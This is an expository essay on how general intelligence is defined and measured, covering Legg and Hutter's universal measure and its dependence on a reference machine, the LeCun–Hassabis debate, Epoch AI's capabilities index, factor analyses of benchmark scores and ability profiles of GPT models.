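The measure gives more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct because its rule is simpler, and the measure likewise favours agents that expect simple rules. How simple an environment is differs from how easy it is. An intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

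Legg and Hutter check the measure on a series of agents. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. An agent with a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation ranks higher. One whose table covers the last two cycles ranks higher still, because it can exploit an environment that rewards alternating between two actions. Another looks two rewards ahead, and will climb a playground slide for no reward to collect a larger one on the way down. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, ranks below the agent with the simplest table. It would win easily at chess, but chess is one environment with a long description, and Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns elsewhere.

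Legg and Hutter argue that each added ability raises the score in general, because the more flexible agent can adapt to every regularity that the simpler one can. This ignores the time it takes to learn. A table covering two cycles has more entries to fill, so the simpler agent may score higher at first. Take-the-best beat regression on small samples for the same reason. How much this matters here depends on how early the heavily weighted environments give their rewards.

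AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights them by 2^(−K), and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run it, since K is not computable. But AIXI shows that the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to this measure, because some agents are better than others when the environments are weighted unequally.

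### Changing the reference machine

The remaining choice is the reference machine, which is in effect a programming language. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give an example. On a machine like the language Lisp, environments built from lists have short programs and so carry more weight. On a machine like Prolog, environments built from logical rules do. Suppose two agents differ only in one environment of each kind, with these invented numbers:

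| Environment | A's score | B's score | Length and weight, Lisp-like machine | Length and weight, Prolog-like machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 7 bits, 1/128 |
| Rules | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6 bits, 1/64 | 4 bits, 1/16 |

On the Lisp-like machine, these environments add 0.116 to A's total and 0.050 to B's. On the Prolog-like machine, they add 0.020 to A's and 0.052 to B's, so the order reverses. A is 0.6 ahead in one environment and 0.6 behind in the other, so the agent that does better in the environment with the shorter program ranks higher.

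The invariance theorem might seem to prevent this. Any universal computer can simulate any other using a translator program whose length doesn't depend on what the other machine is computing, so an object's Kolmogorov complexities on the two machines differ by at most a constant. For many purposes, that makes the choice of machine unimportant. If a file has a complexity of a million bits and the translator takes 1,000, switching machines changes its complexity by at most 0.1%.

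No program length in the table above changes by more than 4 bits, so the theorem holds with a constant of 4, but the ranking still reverses. Because the measure puts K in an exponent, a difference of 4 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 16, and a difference of 10 bits changes it by a factor of 1,024. One environment's weight can rise by this factor while another's falls. Most of the weight also lies on environments with very short programs, where a few bits are a large part of the length.

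*Universal Intelligence* concedes that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines being compared are simple. But measuring a machine's simplicity requires another reference machine. The physicist Markus Müller tried to avoid this circularity by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but the stable set of weights he was looking for doesn't exist.

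### How far the order can move

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, worked out how bad the problem can get. Hutter had helped to invent the measure, and they describe their results as "entirely negative". They use a slightly different version of the measure, with discounted rewards. They call a set of weights a universal prior if it gives every computable environment a positive weight.

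Their main tool turns one universal prior into another by shrinking all the weights by the same factor and giving the freed weight to a single environment. Every environment still has positive weight, so the new prior is also universal. They give the extra weight to an environment in which one first action leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, and every other first action leads to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever.

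Suppose A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.4 under the original weights, and they begin with different actions. A new weighting gives 0.9 to an environment where B's first action leads to heaven and A's to hell, and scales the original weights by 0.1. A's new score is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and B's is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94. Any weight above 2/7 on that environment reverses their order. With a weight of 0.999, every agent that always starts with the same action scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on that action.

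Leike and Hutter used this construction to show that AIXI, the most intelligent agent when measured with its own machine, can score arbitrarily close to 0 when measured with another, while the best agents there score close to 1. Any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some universal prior. They concluded that the measure is subjective and that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only relative to a particular machine.

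Leike and Hutter also found a universal prior under which all agents tie if rewards matter for only a limited number of steps, m. On the machine that produces this prior, every program begins with m extra bits, one for each step, which determine whether the machine swaps the agent's action for the opposite one. All combinations of these bits have equal weight, so each action is as likely to be swapped as not, whatever the agent does. The result is the same tie as in the no-free-lunch theorem, which the measure was meant to avoid. Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the tie disappears if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

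Another of their examples shows why a bad machine harms an agent more than a predictor. They give AIXI a "dogmatic" prior, which puts a large weight on the possibility that departing from some fixed policy leads to hell. AIXI then follows the policy as long as its expected reward from doing so stays above a tiny ε. Its observations can't correct the prior, because the environment containing hell looks exactly like the ordinary one until AIXI departs from the policy. If the task is to predict bits and the policy gets one in three right, AIXI will too, which is worse than tossing a coin.

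A pure predictor with bad initial assumptions can recover because it keeps receiving data whatever it predicts. When a universal predictor faces a sequence that follows a computable rule, its total number of errors has a limit that depends on the sequence's complexity, and changing machines moves that limit by only a constant. No such theorem is known for AIXI. Requiring the machines to have short translators might not help either. With ε at 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs at most 10 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one. The length of a translator in the other direction depends mainly on the complexity of the policy, which can be very simple.

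Comparing policies by dominance avoids weights but does not rank them. A policy is Pareto optimal in a set of environments if no other policy dominates it there. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal among all computable environments, which seemed to count in its favour, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is. For any two policies that behave differently, some environment rewards only an action that the first takes and the second doesn't. That environment can be described with a finite history and one action, so it is computable even if the policies aren't. It also has finitely many states, so restricting the comparison to finite-state environments would not help.

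These proofs use contrived examples to show that bad machines exist. Finding out whether two sensible choices of machine would rank real agents differently requires an experiment.

### A practical test on one small machine

Legg and Veness built such a test four years before these proofs. Their reference machine runs a programming language called BF, which has only eight symbols. They generate random programs, run each one as an environment, and average the rewards an agent earns. Random sampling produces short programs more often than long ones, so they get the weights without calculating K. They throw out programs that run for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. One bit in each program determines whether to reverse the sign of all rewards, so an agent that acts at random averages zero.

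They tested six kinds of agent:

1. one that acts at random
2. one that tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations
3. three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation
4. MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI

With 100,000 cycles in each environment, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness had expected, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI no longer came first because its detailed model of the world took longer to learn, but the other agents kept their order. Legg and Veness tried to adjust MC-AIXI to do well in short trials too, but their first attempts failed.

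The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols available to each memory cell, swapped the order in which programs output rewards and observations, or allowed more computing time. This is some evidence that rankings don't depend on tiny details of the machine. But all of these were variants of BF, and comparing BF with a machine built around lists or logic would have been a harder test. Legg and Veness acknowledge that they tried only one machine, but find it somewhat encouraging that it was the first one they picked. They also judged the test by whether it ranked agents as they expected, so it is less useful where people disagree about the right order.

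They make two further suggestions. One is to let agents practise on sample environments before the test, which they expect would allow very powerful agents such as AIXI to score well on any machine. Practice would help with the heaven-and-hell example, because an agent that had seen such environments would know which action to take. But the agent's score would then depend partly on preparation for that particular machine.

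The other suggestion is to use a machine that resembles the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. The machine would then weight each challenge roughly by how often agents meet it in reality. This would make the measure much more useful, but the machine would be far harder to build. Its designer would also have to decide what the real world contains and how often each thing occurs, which is the choice that averaging over all environments was supposed to make unnecessary.

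### Environments as voters

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, compares agents in pairs instead of giving them numerical scores. He treats environments as voters in an election, each voting for whichever agent earns more reward in it. Winning by 10,000 counts for no more than winning by 0.00001. Alexander defends this by noting that for any environment there is another that is identical except that all its rewards are 10,000 times larger.

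Majority voting would not give a ranking. Suppose three agents finish in the order A, B, C in one environment, B, C, A in another, and C, A, B in a third. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two of the three environments. Arrow's impossibility theorem generalises the problem. With finitely many voters and at least three candidates, only a dictatorship satisfies two modest conditions: the result respects unanimous preferences, and the order of two candidates depends only on how voters rank those two. Here a dictatorship would mean that one environment decides the whole ranking. That would be a poor test of intelligence, because for any agent there is another that gets the same score by ignoring all its observations and repeating the actions the first agent takes in that environment.

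With infinitely many voters there is a way out. It uses a mathematical object called an ultrafilter, which is a list of the sets of environments that count as winning coalitions. The list has to satisfy four conditions:

1. The empty set is not a winning coalition.
2. Adding environments to a winning coalition leaves it winning.
3. The environments that two winning coalitions have in common also form a winning coalition.
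4. For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others wins.

Agent A is more intelligent than agent B if the environments where A earns more reward form a winning coalition. Any two agents are comparable under this definition, and cycles can't occur. If A earns more than B throughout one winning coalition, and B earns more than C throughout another, then A earns more than C wherever the two coalitions overlap, and that overlap is also a winning coalition.

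The order now depends on the ultrafilter. Some ultrafilters are dictatorial, meaning that a single environment decides the whole ranking. Non-dictatorial ultrafilters exist, but mathematicians can prove that nobody could write one down. If A and B each win in infinitely many environments on the list, A ranks higher under one non-dictatorial ultrafilter and B ranks higher under another.

Versatility also counts for little in Alexander's comparison. He considers a team that acts like A in some environments and like B in the others, choosing between them by what it observes, and proves that the team always ties with A or with B. Suppose the team can always tell from its first observation which agent will do better, and acts like that one. It would never do worse than either agent and would beat each of them in some environments, but it would still rank no higher than the better of the two.

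Dependence on a parameter can be treated as a feature rather than a defect, and Alexander leans towards this view of ultrafilters. He compares an agent with a copy of itself that stops as soon as it has earned a total reward of 1. If environments can also impose penalties, the copy avoids some later losses but misses some later gains. He argues that which of the two is more intelligent ought to depend on how averse to risk we are. He suspects there are many such hidden parameters, and describes the ultrafilter as a "convenient catch-all parameter" for them.

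One can defend the choice of reference machine in the same way. It can be seen as a statement about which environments an agent is likely to face, and a ranking can reasonably change when that statement does. People who defend the measure this way can keep the formula, but they accept the central claim of ecological rationality, that an agent is better or worse only relative to some set of environments.

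### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, gave his view on The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast episode published on 15 December. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange that followed. LeCun said that "general intelligence" really refers to human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. He called people's impression that they are general "simply an illusion". His example was chess, which he said humans play badly because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves. He made a similar point in an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, where he called artificial general intelligence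 (AGI) "kind of a misnomer".

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted, citing the no-free-lunch theorem, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. He meant by generality that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers human brains and today's large AI models approximately general in this sense. He found it remarkable that humans had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

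LeCun and three co-authors developed his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny confusing the two terms and argue that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if brains are approximately universal computers, which they don't think is obvious, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They write that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

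The no-free-lunch theorem does little to settle whether general intelligence can be ranked independently of environments, because both sides accept it and it applies only when every possible problem counts equally. Goldfeder and colleagues use it to argue that truly general AI is not feasible. They add that a finite supply of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves almost nothing for each, but an agent doesn't have to spread its energy evenly. The weights in Legg and Hutter's measure have a finite total, so some finite set of environments accounts for 99% of it, and an agent could concentrate on those.

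Leike and Hutter prove that agents a computer could run can get arbitrarily close to the highest possible score. They do this by storing the actions AIXI would take over the first k steps in a table. The table would be enormous, and nobody could calculate its entries. So Goldfeder and colleagues are right that nobody can build such an agent in practice, but this doesn't follow from the no-free-lunch theorem.

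Hassabis's definition has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't rank anything. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could also run any learning program, so it would be as general as a brain by his definition. The differences people care about, such as how quickly an agent learns and how much data it needs, disappear once time, memory and data are unlimited.

Unlimited resources also don't guarantee success when an agent has to act as well as predict. Leike and Hutter cite a proof that no agent can learn to get arbitrarily close to the best possible reward, and stay there, in every computable environment. A weaker goal, getting close on average over time, is achievable. But the agent they describe reaches it by exploring so much that it takes actions it knows are very likely to be damaging or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, since all its options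 there are about equally bad.

LeCun's claim that humans are specialised gets some support from Legg and Hutter, who wondered in 2007 whether humans would score much higher on their measure than some learning algorithms. Much of the human brain processes information from human senses, and most computable environments don't supply any. Legg and Veness describe an experiment by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people and a simple Q-learning program took the same test. The environments had three, six or nine states with random connections between them, and the people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect that such random structure suits algorithms better than people. The experiment shows that in some environments a general-purpose human has no advantage over a very simple learner, but it gives little evidence of how many such environments there are or how much they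 should count.

On Legg and Hutter's measure, how general humans are depends on the reference machine. Humans would score higher with a machine that has short programs for objects, faces and conversations than with one that has short programs for random networks. The chess example similarly depends on the choice of task. Magnus Carlsen is weak if the task is to play as well as a computer, but humans look very capable if the task is to invent games worth playing. LeCun and Hassabis each picked a task that supports their conclusion, but neither specified how much weight it should get.

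They were closer on current AI than the exchange suggests. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that Hassabis thought today's systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. The Decoder reported that by Google's developer conference later that year, he believed AGI was possible within five years. Even if they agreed on that forecast, they could still disagree about whether "general" is the right word for the resulting system.

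### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal for AI research, arguing that AGI has no agreed meaning, that existing definitions are inadequate, and that AI can be extremely useful without being general. They think a good definition must be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as not feasible, and definitions based on human abilities as inconsistent, because such definitions call something general that isn't.

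Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An AI system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure progress by how quickly an agent acquires new skills. They argue against using a fixed list of skills because the number of possible skills is unlimited. To reach SAI, they favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and world models, which let a system simulate the results of its actions.

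Goldfeder and colleagues support their case for specialisation partly with examples such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins by targeting that one problem. Training one model on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them, if the tasks compete for the model's capacity. So they expect that an AI that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry would lose to a specialist at each task. This is reasonable when the generalist and the specialist have the same resources, and it implies that their ranking would reverse between some tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a broad system might match specialists by containing them, as in models that send each query to a different part of the network. Hassabis could fairly call such a system general, though its success would depend on sending each query to the right part.

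SAI changes what is measured, but ranking agents by it still requires choosing tasks. Suppose agent A masters one task in 2 hours and another in 20, while agent B needs 10 hours for each. B is faster on average, taking 10 hours to A's 11. If the first task counts twice as much as the second, A becomes faster, with an average of 8 hours. The ranking also depends on the standard for mastery. An agent that quickly reaches 80% accuracy and then stalls is the faster learner if the pass mark is 75%, but never passes if it is 90%.

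Goldfeder and colleagues limit the tasks outside the human domain to those with "utility", a word they deliberately leave undefined. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible definitions, but consider the choice largely separate from their argument. Leaving it undefined may be acceptable in a long-term goal for a research field, but to say which of two existing systems is more adaptable, someone would have to name the tasks, set the pass marks and decide how much each task counts.

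## One capability index for many benchmarks

The choice of tasks and weights matters much less if every task ranks the models in nearly the same order, because almost any weighting will then give nearly that order too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has found a lot of agreement among existing benchmarks. It uses this agreement to give each model a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks.

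### Fitting the index

Few models take every benchmark, and a simple average would favour those that happened to take easy ones. Epoch instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Plotting the score against capability gives an S-shaped curve that is flat near 0%, rises through 50% where C equals D, and flattens again near 100%. A larger α makes the middle of the curve steeper.

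Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above both difficulties. On ARC-AGI, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966, which gives an expected score of 72%. On WeirdML, it is 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.368, which gives 59%. These two scores are therefore evidence of the same capability, which lets Epoch compare models that took different tests. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an index.

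A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. If models that do well elsewhere do badly on some benchmark, the program gives that benchmark a high difficulty. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs fixed points. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The current version uses Bayesian methods, which give each of the other models a range of plausible values.

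All the slopes are positive, so the formula assumes that the more capable of two models has a higher expected score on every benchmark. It treats any higher score by the less capable model as noise. The program will produce a ranking whether or not this assumption is true, so the evidence for it has to come from how well the formula reproduces the actual scores.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this with an earlier version of the index, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. This figure is somewhat inflated because the formula had been fitted to the same scores. A harder test used time horizons. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Ho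 and colleagues estimated the relationship between capability and time horizon from about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data.

The index still depends on a choice of weights, because selecting benchmarks has the same effect as weighting them. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence, even with the same questions. They also think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field.

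### How far benchmarks agree

To see how far benchmarks agree without assuming the formula, Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between 15 of them. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at coding too. (One passage of the write-up reverses these figures, but Epoch AI confirms the order given here in its newsletter.)

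If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two tests with a rank correlation of 0.79 agree on the order of about four in five pairs of models. At 0.68, which is typical of two benchmarks from different fields, they agree on about three in four, which is far more than chance would produce but still leaves about a quarter of the pairs in reverse order.

Principal component analysis summarises the agreement among many benchmarks. It finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, then the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Greg Burnham applied it to the data behind the index in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The first component captured about half of the variance. All its weights were positive, and the largest were similar, ranging from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics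 problems) to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). A model with a high score on this component therefore tends to do better on all the benchmarks. Burnham had to fill in missing scores using the five most similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than they are.

Other researchers have found a larger share. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. These figures are hard to compare, partly because the share depends on the number of tests. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. With a correlation of 0.5, the share is 75% for two tests, 60% for five and 54% for twelve.

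A wide range of release dates can also raise the correlation between two tests. Suppose two tests each rank twelve models, three from each of four years. Both tests put every newer model above every older one, but they put the three models from each year in opposite orders. The squared differences in rank are 4, 0 and 4 within each year, or 32 across all four years, and the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 32/(12 × 143) = 0.89. Despite this high correlation, a buyer choosing between any two models from the same year would find that the tests disagree about which is better.

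Real benchmarks can cover a wide range too. The models with known time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. According to Epoch AI, the highest index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A 13-point gain in the index is enough to raise a model's ARC-AGI score from 20% to 80%.

Researchers can correct for this by predicting each score from the model's release date and analysing only what is left over. When Krakauer did so, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, made the same correction for 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately. The first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. That drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from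 a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. The correction also removes real progress, since later models are mostly better, but it shows more fairly how far benchmarks agree about models from the same period. A strong general factor remained in both studies.

### "Claudiness" and further dimensions

Burnham's second component gives high positive weights to tests of agentic work, such as operating a computer or running a factory in a video game, and negative weights to tests of video understanding, visual physics and advanced mathematics. A colleague to whom Burnham showed it recognised it as a description of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Burnham named it "Claudiness". The component was only slightly larger than one would expect from random data, but it matches Anthropic's known emphasis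 on coding agents.

Later data support the pattern. Epoch AI now also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, which keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index but use only the scores from one field. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160, but less well elsewhere. A model with 157 on both would rank above it in general and below it in mathematics. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than expected from their general index. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since it was less than one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

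Researchers have not agreed on how many dimensions there are. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ryan Kearns describes an early study of 29 models that found three factors. Zhu cites another study that found eight factors among 60 models. The number depends on the data and on the statistical rule for deciding when a factor is large enough to keep.

One way to settle the matter is to test how well each structure predicts answers that were not used to fit it. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six structures on data from more than 4,000 models. A general factor combined with an independent factor for each benchmark gave the best predictions. A more flexible version, which let the benchmark factors correlate, fit the known data slightly better but predicted new answers much worse, because of the same overfitting that made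 regression predict worse than take-the-best.

Zhu tried to predict each of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from a model's results on the other eleven. A simple average of the other results explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors did better than the average with linear methods but worse with methods that use decision trees. A single index therefore captures most of what these benchmarks measure, and several factors may add a little more, which can still be enough to change the order of two models that are close together.

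### Putting people on the same scale

A single index works much less well when the ranking includes people. Science and engineering graduates score about 98% on ARC-AGI. On GPQA Diamond, highly skilled people working outside their own field score 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Many AI models, by contrast, score high on GPQA and low on ARC-AGI. No single number can describe both groups, because the group with the higher capability should do better on both tests.

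In August 2026, a group of researchers dealt with this by extending Epoch's index to four axes. Each test-taker has four skills instead of one capability, and each benchmark has a weight for each skill. In simplified notation:

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

The θs are the test-taker's skills, the a's are the benchmark's weights (all positive), d is its difficulty, and g is the expected score from guessing. A strong skill can make up for a weak one, because only the weighted sum matters. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the fitting program did not converge.

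They entered nine groups of people as test-takers alongside the AI models, from average adults to committees of experts. They named the axes after the benchmarks that depended most on each one:

- fluid intelligence, for abstract puzzles
- scientific knowledge and reasoning
- agentic capabilities, for long practical tasks
- legacy question answering, for older tests that are now mostly too easy

The four-axis version predicted left-out scores far better than a single index did. In its main results, AI models scored above every human group on the scientific axis. On fluid intelligence they had probably passed average people but not experts, and on the agentic axis they were roughly level with skilled generalists. People scored higher than the models on the legacy axis, but nobody had tested the latest models on the benchmarks that define it.

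Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Many different sets of skills and weights can fit so few scores equally well, and at first repeated runs of the program produced two different sets of axes. The researchers therefore added two assumptions as priors. The first is a fixed order among some human groups, in which an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis and a committee is at least as good as each of its members. The second, weaker assumption is that each new release in a family of AI models tends to improve on the last, and by more when more time has passed between them.

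With both assumptions in place, all ten runs produced the same axes. Four runs placed the human groups differently from the other six, mainly on the agentic axis, but fit the scores just as well. In those four, the best AI models ranked below the average person on fluid intelligence. So even after the researchers have chosen the axes, we can't yet tell from the data whether AI models have overtaken the average person at abstract puzzles. The results also don't show that experts dominate generalists, because the researchers assumed this.

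### One ability or many

Burnham offers two explanations for the general component in AI benchmarks. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities at once and the scores rise together.

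Benchmark results look much the same whether they come from one general ability or many unrelated skills. Suppose ten skills have nothing in common and each needs its own training data. If one developer can afford twice as much data for every skill as another, its model will score higher on all ten tests. With enough developers of different sizes, the scores will show a strong general factor, although the skills share only the size of the developer's budget.

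The two explanations make different predictions about an eleventh, unusual test that no developer has prepared for. The models should finish in roughly their usual order in the deep world, while in the contingent world the general factor is of little use for predicting which will do best. Burnham suggests looking for such a test, but sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual. Benchmarks on which the top models do badly also attract more attention, so the well-known ones are not a fair sample.

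The history of AI has examples of both patterns. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict text from the web and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks. Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He sees stronger evidence in the large sums that developers spend on training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if one ability determined performance on every task. That spending is also compatible with a mixture of the two, in which training on one task helps with others but not enough to satisfy customers. The spending can also leave some models better prepared than others for a given test.

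Which explanation is right matters for forecasting. If the contingent view is closer to the truth, AI models can keep improving across the board only as long as developers can pay for each improvement separately. A high index would then predict performance well only on tasks that developers have worked on.

### What a general factor says about causes

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people for more than a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, g, to explain it. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) compares the human results with those of 591 language models. The average correlation between tests was 0.73 for the models, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the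 variance in the models, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

This does not mean that AI models have more general intelligence than people. Ilić and Gignac note that the AI tests had a median of 300 questions, far more than human tests. Longer tests have less random error, which raises correlations. On the shorter AI tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The AI tests also covered a narrower range of abilities and included no spatial tasks. Krakauer adds that AI models are not a natural population, because developers build each model to improve on its predecessors and often train different models on overlapping text.

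Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity in the mind that causes the scores to correlate. Supporters of psychological g can point out that general factors from very different, independently assembled sets of tests correlate above 0.95 with one another, and that g predicts education and job performance.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that factor analysis can't establish a common cause. If all the correlations among a set of tests are positive, factor analysis will always find a general factor on which every test has a positive weight. Shalizi generated a thousand random sets of positive correlations among five tests, and a single factor described 47% of the variance on average, although no common cause had produced the numbers. Burnham's figure of about half is therefore not,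 on its own, evidence of a single ability.

The positive correlations still need an explanation, but it doesn't have to be a single ability. Godfrey Thomson showed this in the 1910s with a model in which each test draws on many small, independent abilities. Suppose there are 100 of them, all equally important, and each test uses a random 60. Any two tests will share about 36 abilities, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60 = 0.6. An analysis of ten such tests would find a strong general factor, even though no ability affects all the tests or matters more than any other.

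A general factor in Thomson's model would still help predict scores. Someone who did well on nine of the tests would probably do well on a tenth that drew on the same 100 abilities, but the factor would not help predict their score on a test that drew on different abilities. To find out whether AI models share a single underlying ability, researchers would need to intervene, for example by training a model on one kind of task and measuring how much it improves at others.

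### Reporting a profile instead

Another option is to report several scores and leave them separate. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities, and give each a maximum of 10%. Their results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, were as follows:

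| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and better on seven, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The totals alone could not support this conclusion, since a model with 57% might have been worse than one with 27% at something important.

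The totals depend on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to reward breadth. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, so counting that ability twice as much as each of the others would lower its total from 57% to 52%. A reader who saw only the total, and not the profile, would miss that zero on an ability any office worker needs. But when each of two systems scores higher than the other on some abilities, anyone who wants a single ranking still has to choose weights.

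A profile also depends on the choice of categories, and categories that suit people may not suit AI models. Ilić and Gignac expected their tests to fall into four groups from the same theory of human abilities, but they found a general factor and only one narrower factor, which combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing. The four-axis model divides abilities in yet another way. Even a well-chosen profile predicts performance on a new task only if someone knows which abilities the task requires.

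## Why two tests rank the same language models differently

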